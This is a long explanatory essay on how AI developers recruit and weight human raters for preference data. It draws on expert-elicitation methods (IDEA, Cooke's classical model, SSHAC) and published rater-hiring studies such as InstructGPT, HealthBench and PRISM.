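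*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* recommends the protocol for conservation science, where it says money and practical constraints have discouraged formal elicitation. The group doesn't need to meet in person. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people with varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef worked remotely in eight randomly chosen groups to estimate 14 future events there. An online feedback pool works under similar conditions.

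### Scoring experts with seed questions

IDEA can give all its experts equal weight. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model, which tests experts and gives more weight to those who do better. The test consists of seed questions from the experts' own field, with answers that the analyst knows, or will know later, but the experts don't. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a panel at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC): of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested in 2016, how many had salmonella?

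The expert answers with three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. An expert who answers 100, 300 and 900 gives a 5% chance that the truth is below 100, a 50% chance that it is below 300 and a 95% chance that it is below 900. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bands. The true answer was 200, which falls in this expert's second band.

For a well-calibrated expert, 5% of true answers should fall in the lowest band, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. With 20 seed questions, that means 1, 9, 9 and 1. To measure how far an expert is from this pattern, the analyst calculates

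$$G = 2\sum_{i=1}^{4} n_i \ln\frac{n_i}{e_i}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of true answers in band $i$ and $e_i$ is the number expected there. An empty band adds nothing, and a perfect match gives $G=0$.

If an expert has counts of 1, 10, 8 and 1, the outer bands match the expected counts exactly and contribute zero. The middle two give $10\ln(10/9) = 1.05$ and $8\ln(8/9) = -0.94$, so $G$ is twice their sum, or about 0.22. For an overconfident expert with counts of 6, 4, 4 and 6, $G$ is about 30. Twelve of the 20 true answers fell outside this expert's ranges, which should have missed only two.

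The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a $G$ at least this large by chance. Analysts take it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, since the four counts must add up to 20. The first expert scores 0.97, and the overconfident one scores about 0.0000014.

Calibration alone would let experts pass by being vague. If someone gives such wide ranges that no true answer ever falls outside them, the counts might be 0, 10, 10 and 0, with a respectable score of 0.24. The second score, for information, therefore rewards narrow ranges. The analyst takes an interval slightly wider than everyone's answers to a question and compares the expert's bands with a flat distribution over it:

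$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{w_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability in band $i$ (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 or 0.05) and $w_i$ is the share of the interval that the band covers. On an interval from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 10, 50 and 90 scores 0.04. The analyst averages this score over the questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions. If the three experts above always gave ranges like the ones just described, they would score as follows:

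| Expert | True answers in each band | $G$ | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Overconfident | 6, 4, 4, 6 | 30.0 | 0.0000014 | 1.15 | 0.0000016 |
| Vague | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 4.2 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.009 |

Even without a cut-off, the well-calibrated expert gets about 98% of the weight and the vague one gets nearly all the rest. The overconfident expert gets almost none despite giving narrow ranges, because calibration scores can differ by a factor of many thousands, while information scores usually differ by only a factor of a few.

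The results sometimes don't match academic rank. EFSA describes a panel on dam failures in which engineers generally did better than academics on the seed questions, perhaps because they had more practical experience. The engineers' judgments therefore got more weight.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) covers 33 professional studies from 2006 to early 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in all but one study. This is weak evidence, because the comparison used the same seed questions that were used to set the performance weights.

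The quantities that the panels met to estimate rarely become known, so Colson and Cooke used the seed questions to test the weights. They set the weights with 80% of the questions, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights had the better combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights scored better in 42.

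The gain from performance weighting came from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, the average calibration score in the 49 studies was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. So the ranges from equal weighting were well calibrated but wide. If a developer mainly wants to avoid overconfidence, a varied panel with equal weights may be good enough.

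Critics have doubted that the advantage of performance weights lasts beyond the seed questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, raised this doubt and also asked whether the scoring rewards experts for reporting each belief honestly. In a reply, Cooke (2008) called the first the most important issue Clemen had raised. Clemen had removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, but a result at least that good would occur by chance 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they enlarged the set to 40.

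Colson and Cooke respond that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. They imagine two experts, one who gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and one who gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, the experts have done equally well, so they get equal weight and their combined prediction is 50%. If one of the tails is removed and used as the test, the first expert's record looks better than the second's. The first expert then gets four times the weight, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32%, even though the removed toss was a tail. Removing a head lowers the combined chance of heads in the same way, so each removal shifts the weights against the outcome being tested.

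The example shows a bias, but it uses a simpler weighting rule than Cooke's and doesn't show how much of the critics' result the bias explains. The main defence of the method also comes from its inventor. Individual sets of weights can depend heavily on which seed questions are used. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, only eight experts ever received any weight in the test, and seven of those eight each went from no weight to all of it depending on which 13 questions the analysts used. In one of the 33 studies, from San Diego, performance weights did worse than equal weights no matter how many questions the analysts used to set them.

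A shuffling test by Cooke and colleagues gives better evidence that experts really differ. They randomly redistributed each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. If only luck separated the experts, the real panel's average calibration should beat 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. The team estimates that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. Around three-quarters of the 530 experts scored below 0.05 for calibration, so professional standing does not guarantee that experts can judge how much they know.

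Asking experts how uncertain they are also improves the best guess. In the salmonella question, the average of 48 experts' middle estimates was 533, far above the true 200. Combining the experts' whole distributions first and then taking the middle of the result gave an estimate close to 200. Over 570 questions, the error from averaging middle estimates was typically 1.46 times the error from combining distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error from combining them with performance weights. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require scoring the experts. The same may hold for raters. If so, a developer should ask them how sure they are before trying to find out who is best.

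### The centre, body and range of defensible views

There is little data for checking a forecast of an earthquake that strikes a nuclear plant once in ten thousand years. In the 1980s, two large studies gave very different earthquake hazards for the same plants in the eastern United States. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) concluded in the 1990s that many of the problems came from how such studies were run. US nuclear regulators have used the committee's procedure, also known as SSHAC, ever since.

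Under SSHAC, a study must capture "the centre, body and range of the technically defensible interpretations" of the evidence. The centre is the best-supported interpretation, the body is the spread of alternatives that carries most of the probability, and the range extends to unlikely interpretations that the evidence can't rule out. The committee originally asked for the interpretations that the informed technical community would hold, which could be read as a call to poll seismologists. Regulators later replaced this with the test of defensibility. A study can now include a model with only one supporter, or exclude a popular one, depending on whether the model's data and reasoning are sound.

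SSHAC also separates the people who argue for a view from those who decide how much weight it gets. Proponents present and defend a particular model, often one they built. Resource experts supply data. Evaluators question both groups in workshops and set aside any favourite model. They then assign a probability to each defensible interpretation and explain their reasons in writing. They don't weight a model by how many proponents it has. A separate review panel checks that the evaluators considered the full range of views and justified their weights. One person may be a proponent on one issue and an evaluator on another, but must make clear which role they are playing.

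This separation between advocates and evaluators suggests a way to use people with high stakes in a feedback pool. A diabetic could argue for blunt warnings about insulin, and a company that sells glucose monitors could argue for mentioning them, while evaluators set the reward. The developer would still have to find evaluators whom both sides trust, and its own staff might not qualify.

### What preference data can borrow

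The matrix carries over most easily. For the tablet question, the rows might be how slow-release coatings work, which tablets people crush, and what makes tablets hard to swallow. The columns might be pharmacists, nurses, family carers and patients. Filling in the matrix would show that a pool of pharmacists understands the coatings well but may know little about the other two topics.

The work a panel requires is a bigger obstacle. EFSA's hypothetical project has four months to answer its question, while a developer needs judgements on many thousands of pairs. EFSA has the same problem on a smaller scale, because a risk model can contain many unknown quantities. Its working group roughly estimates each quantity with a margin of error, then moves one at a time to the low and high ends of its margin to see how much the final result changes. Only the most influential quantities get a full panel.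 A developer could likewise change the ratings on one subject at a time, see how far the model's behaviour shifts and how much harm that could do, and reserve expert panels for subjects like drug doses.

Seed questions work for factual ratings. A developer could show raters pairs of answers about tablets whose coatings a pharmacist has already looked up, and ask how likely each answer is to be correct. When raters say 80%, they should be right about 80% of the time. But a choice between two answers reveals less about a rater than three quantiles do, so the test needs more questions. If the pass mark is 15 out of 20, a rater who is right 60% of the time will pass about 13% of the time, and one who is right 80% of the time will fail about 20% of the time.

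Questions of value have no seed answers, because no later event will reveal how much warmth a chatbot should give up for safety. If the developer's staff write the answer key, the calibration score measures agreement with the staff, which is useful only for raters in Coyne's extension role. If the majority's opinion is the key, raters in the minority are given less weight just for disagreeing. Professional training doesn't supply a key either, since even psychiatrists disagree when they rate the same chatbot answers.

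Even in a dispute about values, some predictions can be tested with seed questions, whose answers can be checked. Experts can estimate how many people will look elsewhere if a chatbot refuses to discuss doses, or what share of users will find a warning rude, and a survey can later check the second estimate. The "surprisingly popular" method, which favours answers that are more common than people predicted, also relies on predictions about other people. But predicting public opinion accurately is not a reason to give someone's own opinion extra weight.

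SSHAC needs no answer key, so it can be applied more widely, but it has trouble with questions of value. Evaluators can reject a moral position that contradicts itself or depends on a false claim about the world. Several positions will usually survive, and the evaluators must then weight them. In an earthquake study, a weight of 0.3 expresses how confident the evaluators are in a model. In a dispute about assisted dying, it could mean the share of the public that holds the position, the evaluators' own moral confidence in it, or the influence its supporters ought to have. These numbers can be very different, and the earthquake studies don't show which one to use. Evaluators can still record the surviving positions and the reasons for each without assigning weights.

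## Published records of how AI developers recruit raters

When AI developers describe their raters, they usually do so in the appendix of a research paper. Coyne finds that technical reports often explain the choice of raters only partly or not at all. Two of the fullest accounts are from 2022, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described the raters for an early assistant.

### Hiring for agreement, hiring for conversation

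OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the judgements of about 40 contractors found through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) lists four criteria for choosing them. The first two were how often candidates agreed with OpenAI's researchers when flagging text that might upset people and when ranking answers by quality. The third was the researchers' score, out of seven, for candidates' own answers to delicate prompts. The fourth was which topics or cultural groups candidates felt able to recognise sensitive speech about. OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement and a score of six, but the final choice was subjective.

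OpenAI wanted a team that was sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, but "for legal reasons" it couldn't hire contractors by demographic criteria, so it used the last question to have candidates assess themselves instead. Self-assessment is a weak test, given how badly Burgman's experts predicted who would do well. A developer might meet the same legal obstacle if it hired people for having diabetes, but probably not if it hired them for being tenants.

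OpenAI later sent the team a voluntary survey, and 19 people replied. Three-quarters were under 35 and about half described themselves as Southeast Asian. Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up 22% each, and Americans 17%.

The screening may have made little difference. OpenAI hired a second group from the same suppliers without the screening test, and its members agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group. They also preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 about as strongly as the screened group did. In another test, OpenAI split its raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the excluded group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. So within this labour pool it hardly mattered which workers OpenAI used. The result is weak evidence about a pool of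 nurses, because every group came through the same suppliers and OpenAI had chosen none of them for subject knowledge.

OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip items that required expertise they lacked. This helps when raters realise they don't know, for example, whether a tablet can be crushed, but the dangerous raters are those who lack the expertise and feel sure anyway. The instructions for the final evaluations also let raters favour a much more helpful answer over a slightly more truthful one, unless the question belonged to a "high stakes domain", such as therapy, loan applications, or medical or legal advice. OpenAI thus distinguished questions by their stakes but had the same people judge all of them.

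Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text mainly affects a minority group, developers may want to give more weight to raters from that group. They could not try this properly because, to save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so there was usually no second rating to weigh against the first.

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes hiring raters on the guess that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be good judges of its answers. Anthropic invited US workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. It then reviewed the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied. It also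 hired through Upwork, with similarly light checks.

Anthropic did not filter workers by agreement. When it checked afterwards, its researchers and the workers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. That rate would be poor if the workers' job were to extend the researchers' judgement, but Anthropic had deliberately left "helpful" and "harmful" to the workers' own intuitions, hoping to benefit from diversity and the wisdom of crowds.

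Twenty people is a small group, though. Even if Anthropic had drawn them at random, there would have been about a two-in-three chance that none of them held a view shared by one person in fifty. The workers' writing ability also didn't ensure that they checked answers carefully, and they often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. Bai and colleagues had not expected them to do much fact-checking, but a rater who doesn't try a link is unlikely to look up a detail such as a tablet's coating.

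*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists a suitable level of education and excellent English as the usual requirements for raters. It also describes the use of agreement tests and detailed instructions to bring raters closer to the researchers' intentions.

### Asking the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, later tried to let the public write a "constitution", a list of principles that steers a model's training. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. They couldn't match by race because they sampled from the list of a survey company, PureSpectrum, whose demographic tools did not allow it.

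Huang and colleagues also screened participants for familiarity with AI. According to the main text, participants had read news about generative AI or talked about it with friends and family. According to the appendix, they had to have done both, talking about it within the last month and reading about it within the last four months. The researchers added the filter because pilots without it had produced more spam. They assumed it would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But plenty of people have heard of a product without both reading about it and discussing it.

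This screen selects people who are curious about AI, which can exclude people who have a stake in it. A man whose benefits office answers his questions through a chatbot is affected by how chatbots behave, but if he never reads about AI, he would have been screened out. This is an odd result for a project that starts from the observation that developers can best anticipate harms by working with the communities affected.

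Still, participants from the general public asked for an AI that was accessible to people with disabilities, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the standard model, especially about disability. Participants without disabilities may have spoken up for disabled people, or some participants may have been disabled themselves. Nobody can tell, because the team chose for privacy reasons not to analyse the answers by demographic group.

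Participants could propose principles as well as vote on them. Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and the researchers multiplied the shares of each group that agreed with a principle. A principle needed a product of about 0.72 to enter the constitution. One with 90% support in one group and 85% in the other scores 0.77 and is included, while one with 98% and 60% scores 0.59 and is not. This method stops the larger group from outvoting the smaller, but it doesn't help a good idea that only a few people in either group have understood, such as a rule about slow-release tablets.

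For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI consulted a more international group of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. It compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI had already run pilot studies of about that size, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. In the 2025 study, participants ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. On average they agreed about 80% of the time with an AI model that ranked the same answers by applying the Spec. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

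The 80% is less reassuring than it sounds because, as OpenAI points out, the ranking model had itself learned from human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. OpenAI also admits that requiring participants to read English "and other criteria", which it doesn't specify, skewed the sample. The company adopted some of the changes that participants' answers suggested, deferred some and rejected others. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about public opinion but had no authority over the result.

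Participants in the same study wrote and rated criteria for a good answer. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published about 15,000 of these criteria for 986 prompts. One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The women in such households have the most at stake, but the English requirement would exclude most of them.

CoVal comes in two versions. The core version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues say that it often reflects the dominant perspectives in the pool. In the Senegal case, it drops a request for Islamic context that the full version keeps. The full version also gives minority ideas a generous share of the score by multiplying each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 therefore counts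 as much as one that 16 people rated 5 on average. This could preserve a pharmacist's warning, but it could equally preserve an unfounded one, because participants never saw the criteria that others had written in and so could not confirm or reject them.

### When every answer is the same

The largest of the public datasets is Meta's Community Alignment, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers hired raters through a data-labelling platform they don't name, at $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. Every rater went through training and attention tests, and staff audited the written explanations.

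Within this pool, 2,215 people form subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. PRISM, an earlier dataset with 1,500 participants, has balanced subsets for the US and the UK only. Zhang and colleagues avoid calling their own subsets representative and use the word only for a separate survey of 15,000 people by the polling company YouGov, which also matched education and region.

The survey found that language models' answers varied less than people's preferences, a problem that recruiting different raters cannot fix. Respondents chose between answers that expressed different values, such as traditional or secular ones, and their choices varied widely in every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose answers in English were almost all secular and focused on self-expression. Developers usually have a model write several answers independently and ask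 raters to pick one. When the models wrote four answers this way, on average only 15% of the sets contained one that leaned traditional. Asking a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models towards particular values using the usual kind of answer set, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about as often as chance would predict. With the more varied sets, the fine-tuned models won about 70% to 90% of the time. An AI judge picked the preferred answers in both cases, so the experiment isolates the effect of the answer sets and doesn't test human raters.

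This matters as much for knowledge as for values. If both answers tell the user to crush the tablets, the nurse cannot vote for a warning, even if every rater is a nurse. Community Alignment lets raters raise such problems in writing, and 44% of its comparisons include a written explanation. A developer that pays for specialists should at least let them write down what is wrong with both answers.

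### Hiring doctors

For HealthBench, its 2025 test of medical answers, OpenAI asked specialists to write criteria instead of voting. The 262 physicians have practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, and the test covers 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. They wrote criteria for 5,000 conversations, most of them generated by AI models. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar test for Chinese medicine, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

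The model GPT-4.1 then marks each answer against the criteria. If one doctor writes that a good answer must warn about slow-release tablets, GPT-4.1 will check every model's answer for that warning from then on, no matter how many generalists prefer a cheerful answer without it.

An answer can still score well without the warning, because HealthBench lets success on one criterion make up for failure on another. If a conversation had 11 criteria of equal weight, an answer that missed only the warning could score 91%. *ClinConsensus* instead describes a threshold that an answer must reach by covering the criteria jointly, so success on one criterion makes up less for failure on another.

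The Decoder reports that OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grading with doctors' and found that the model agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. That makes the model a reasonable substitute for a second doctor, though it may also repeat mistakes that doctors share. HealthBench Consensus, a stricter version of the test, requires validation by at least two physicians. This should remove some individual errors, but also some knowledge that only one doctor had.

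HealthBench's physician raters fill only one column of EFSA's matrix. Physicians know a great deal about drugs but less about practical problems at home, such as an old man being unable to swallow his morning pills. OpenAI may now be able to recruit more widely. Optometry Times (2026) reports that the company offers a free clinicians' version of ChatGPT to verified American physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists. OpenAI could use a list of the verified pharmacists as a sampling frame. It launched the clinicians' version with a second test, HealthBench Professional, for which physicians also wrote the conversations. OpenAI's model outscored physician-written answers on this test, but physicians still had to decide what counted as a good answer.

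*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 clinicians from OpenAI's standing network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists helped improve ChatGPT's responses in conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence. They wrote ideal responses, rated the safety of other responses and advised on the company's approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 responses and found that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o. OpenAI doesn't say how it found or screened the clinicians.

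It reports that the clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed about 73% of the time, on a different task. Whether the clinicians' figure is good depends on how common undesirable responses were. If the clinicians approved of half the responses, two people answering at random at that rate would agree 50% of the time, and 71% to 77% would be 42% to 54% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If they approved of 80%, chance agreement would be 68%, and the same figures would be only 9% to 28% of the way. A developer that publishes raw agreement should also publish the share of responses that raters approved.

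A demographic sample would have been little use here. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A random sample of 1,000 weekly users would include one or two of these people on average, and about 22% of samples would include none. OpenAI therefore had good reason to look for people with special knowledge, but it describes recruiting only clinicians, not people who have been through a suicidal crisis and could say how a chatbot's reply would have struck them.

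Developers are also moving towards specialists outside medicine. In September 2025 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, laid off about 500 generalist "AI tutors" and said that it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. Firms such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor find professionals for developers who don't want to recruit their own. These firms recruit for expertise rather than stakes because they can check a medical licence and set an hourly rate for it, but no credential shows that someone has a personal stake, such as a father who can't swallow tablets.

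### Were stakes ever a criterion?

| Case | Stated aim | Sampling frame | Screening | Demographic quotas | Expertise | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Raters who spot harm and respect different groups' preferences | Contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | Agreement with researchers, a writing test, self-assessment | No, for legal reasons | Not required | No |
| Anthropic's 2022 assistant | Varied data from workers' own intuitions | US workers on Mechanical Turk, plus Upwork | Spot checks of dialogues | None reported | Not required | No |
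| Collective Constitutional AI | Principles that the American public supports | A survey company's respondents | Had read about and discussed generative AI | Age, gender, income, geography | Familiarity with AI only | No |
| OpenAI's public input | Comparing public views with the Model Spec | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Reading English, and unnamed criteria | None reported | Not required | No |
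| Community Alignment | Recording preferences that differ within and between countries | An unnamed labelling platform | Training, attention tests, audits | Balanced subsets by age, gender and ethnicity | Education affects pay | No |
| HealthBench | A realistic test of medical answers | Physicians with practice in 60 countries | Being a physician | None reported | Yes | No |
| Mental-health review | Safer answers for people in distress | OpenAI's clinician network | Not described | None reported | Yes | No |

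A pool marked "no" in the last column may still have included people with a stake. Some of the 1,002 Americans must have had diabetes or cared for a parent, but the researchers didn't ask, so they can't count those people or pick out their judgements. The clinicians also have stakes that the developer might want to know about, since a chatbot that gives good medical advice could take some of their work or greatly lighten their workload.

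The screening for Collective Constitutional AI consisted of two multiple-choice questions about what people had recently read and discussed. With little extra work, two more questions could have asked whether they, or somebody they looked after, took prescription drugs or claimed benefits. A "yes" would not prove that the person knew anything useful, but developers could use the answers to set a minimum number of such people for each subject and see whether they judged differently from other raters.

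The more elaborate pools have mostly supplied principles, tests and research data. Developers publish less about the people who supply everyday preference data for commercial models. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes their tasks and the hiring channel, whereas the company's 2022 paper also reported that about 20 people had produced most of the early data.

Outsiders also need to know which person made which choice. Zhang and colleagues count 115 people behind the comparisons that Anthropic released from that early work, but the data don't separate the choices by person. If ten of the 115 were nurses, nobody outside the company could find their choices or give them more weight. PRISM and Community Alignment separate choices by rater, so researchers can test how a rater's background affects their choices.

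## How well demographics predict views in surveys and simulations

A developer that sets a quota for people over 65 usually wants the views it expects older people to bring. Demographic quotas like those behind Collective Constitutional AI and Community Alignment ensure a range of views only if views follow demographic attributes fairly closely. Researchers can measure how closely they do by trying to predict people's views from their demographics.

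### Guessing a rating from a profile

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets in which Americans rated how intimate, offensive, polite or positive a text was, or whether a conversation with a chatbot was safe. The combined data contains 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, along with each rater's age, gender, race and education.

The team trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict the rating a particular person gave a text. One version received only the text. Another also received the rater's profile, which might describe a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree. A third received the text and the rater's ID number, and a fourth received the text, the profile and the ID number.

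When the texts were new but the model had other ratings by the same raters, the profile improved the predictions a little and the ID number improved them much more. Adding the profile to the ID number didn't improve them further. An ID number contains no information about a person, but the model could use it to link a rater's ratings and learn, for example, that rater 72 is easily offended.

The team then tested the model on raters who were not in its training data. ID numbers could not help with these raters, but profiles should have helped if people with similar profiles judge alike. Adding the profile to the text barely improved the model's predictions.

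The profiles apparently improved predictions by identifying individual raters. In the politeness data, 24 raters were white women in their sixties with a college degree, but only one was a Hispanic woman in her fifties with a college degree, so her profile identified her uniquely. Orlikowski and colleagues found that profiles improved predictions mainly for raters with unique profiles, compared with raters who had common ones. They also consider another explanation, that people with rare profiles have had distinctive experiences that affect their ratings more.

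A model's failure to find a pattern doesn't prove that there is none. For the intimacy task, the model was trained on only 182 raters before being tested on new ones, which is too few to show how Asian graduates in their thirties differ from everyone else. But it was trained on 1,036 raters for the sentiment task, and the profile was no more useful there. The choice of texts may matter more than the number of raters. Orlikowski and colleagues note that earlier studies found the strongest effects when the texts concerned the rater's own group, as when gay raters judge homophobic comments, and most texts in the five datasets aren't of this kind. They also cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics predicted ratings better than raters' ID numbers did.

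### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the assumption that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. Orlikowski and colleagues applied the term to raters in 2023, after finding that demographics added nothing to what a model could learn from each rater's identity.

Group averages can still differ. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, calculated them for three of the same five datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1. Black raters scored the offensiveness of comments 0.052 above the overall average, and white raters 0.018 below it. The gap of 0.07 is a little over a quarter of a step on the five-point scale the raters used.

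This difference reveals little about an individual. If ratings within each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one step, a randomly chosen Black rater would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white rater about 58% of the time. Guessing from race which of the two was more offended would therefore be wrong about 42% of the time.

A demographic quota also depends on guessing people's views from their group. Suppose 60% of a group hold some view, compared with 40% of everyone else. If a developer raises the group's share of the pool from 5% to 15%, the expected share of the pool with that view rises by only 2 percentage points (0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02). In a pool of 40 people, that share typically varies by about 8 points by chance.

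Language models told to answer as a member of a demographic group can exaggerate how much that group's views differ from others'. Occhipinti and colleagues compared the shifts these prompts caused in offensiveness ratings with the real differences between groups. When told to answer as a woman, models trained to follow instructions raised their ratings by 0.039 on average, although women's real average was almost the same as men's. When told to answer as a Black person, the models shifted their ratings by 0.080, compared with a real difference of 0.052. They warn against using such prompts as a substitute for recruiting people from the group.

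Two groups can give the same average rating and still judge differently. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, trained a simple classifier on the same offensiveness ratings and looked at which words it relied on for each gender. Among the most influential words, the weights for men and women correlated at about −0.32. Men and women may therefore be offended about equally often but by different comments. This evidence is indirect because it comes from a classifier's weights rather than from asking raters for their reasons.

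### Small shares of variance and large differences

Researchers often summarise the influence of demographics as the share of the variance in ratings that is associated with differences between groups. A small share does not prove that the groups hardly differ, though it is easy to misread that way.

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) analyses 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, each labelled as sexist or not by six raters. Its statistical model estimates how much each tweet, rater and demographic attribute affects the odds of a "sexist" label. The paper attributes about 92% of the variance to differences between tweets, and the remaining 8% to demographics and unexplained variation. Yet in the same model, the odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black raters as for white raters.

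Both figures need correcting. The model's estimates of the variance are 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for individual raters and 0.30 for the two languages. A model of this type also includes a fixed allowance of about 3.29 for chance. Tweets are still the biggest source of variation, at about 79% of the total, and individual raters account for about 13%. The 92% is the sum of these two and the languages, and the remaining 8% is the allowance for chance. The calculation doesn't include the effects of demographics, so it can't show how large they are.

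The odds ratio of 5.5 compares Black and white raters who live in the same region. All of the roughly 35 Black raters in the analysis lived in Africa, but only five white raters did, so the figure depends on those five people and is poor evidence about Black raters in general. The model also estimates that living in Africa multiplies the odds by 0.06. Combining the two effects gives a Black rater in this study about 0.3 times the odds of a white European, so the Black raters were less likely than white Europeans to call a tweet sexist.

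Suppose, though, that a group really did have 5.5 times the odds. It could still explain almost none of the variance. If a share $q$ of raters belong to the group, and membership adds $\beta$ to the logarithm of the odds, the group accounts for a variance of

$$q(1-q)\beta^2$$

The logarithm of 5.5 is about 1.7. With 35 group members among about 650 raters, the formula gives 0.15, or about 0.3% of the total variance in this study. Yet members of the group would call a tweet sexist about 85% of the time when the other raters are evenly split on it, and 1.6% of the time when only 0.3% of the other raters call it sexist. Most tweets in the study were fairly clear-cut, so even a large difference in odds would rarely change the label.

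The tablet case works the same way. If nurses are 1% of users, knowing whether a user is a nurse explains only about 1% of the variance in which answer people choose, even though 60% of other users and only 5% of nurses choose the dangerous answer. The share is small mainly because nurses are rare. A low share of variance means that an attribute is a poor guide to most people's ratings, but a small group with that attribute may still rate answers very differently from everyone else.

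### What people ask about and what they value

Participants in PRISM chose their own topics, whereas people in the datasets above judged texts that researchers had chosen. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries. The participants first described their background and values, and rated how much various qualities mattered in an AI model. They then held up to six conversations with AI models: two on anything they liked, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and participants scored every answer from 1 to 100.

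The British and American samples, each of about 300 people, matched the census by age, ethnicity and gender, with some skew remaining. In the other countries, the researchers balanced the numbers by region and, where possible, by gender. Overall, the participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, birthplace, ethnicity and religion predicted who raised each one. Some attributes predicted some topics, but people of varied backgrounds raised every topic. Instructing participants to choose a personal or controversial subject also clearly affected which topics they raised. A developer that wants more conversations about religion or abortion can therefore get some of them by asking, without changing who participates.

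People's backgrounds matter for coverage, because a bad answer can only be found if somebody asks the question. But two people who both ask about abortion may want opposite answers, so the range of topics people ask about is weak evidence of the range of their preferences.

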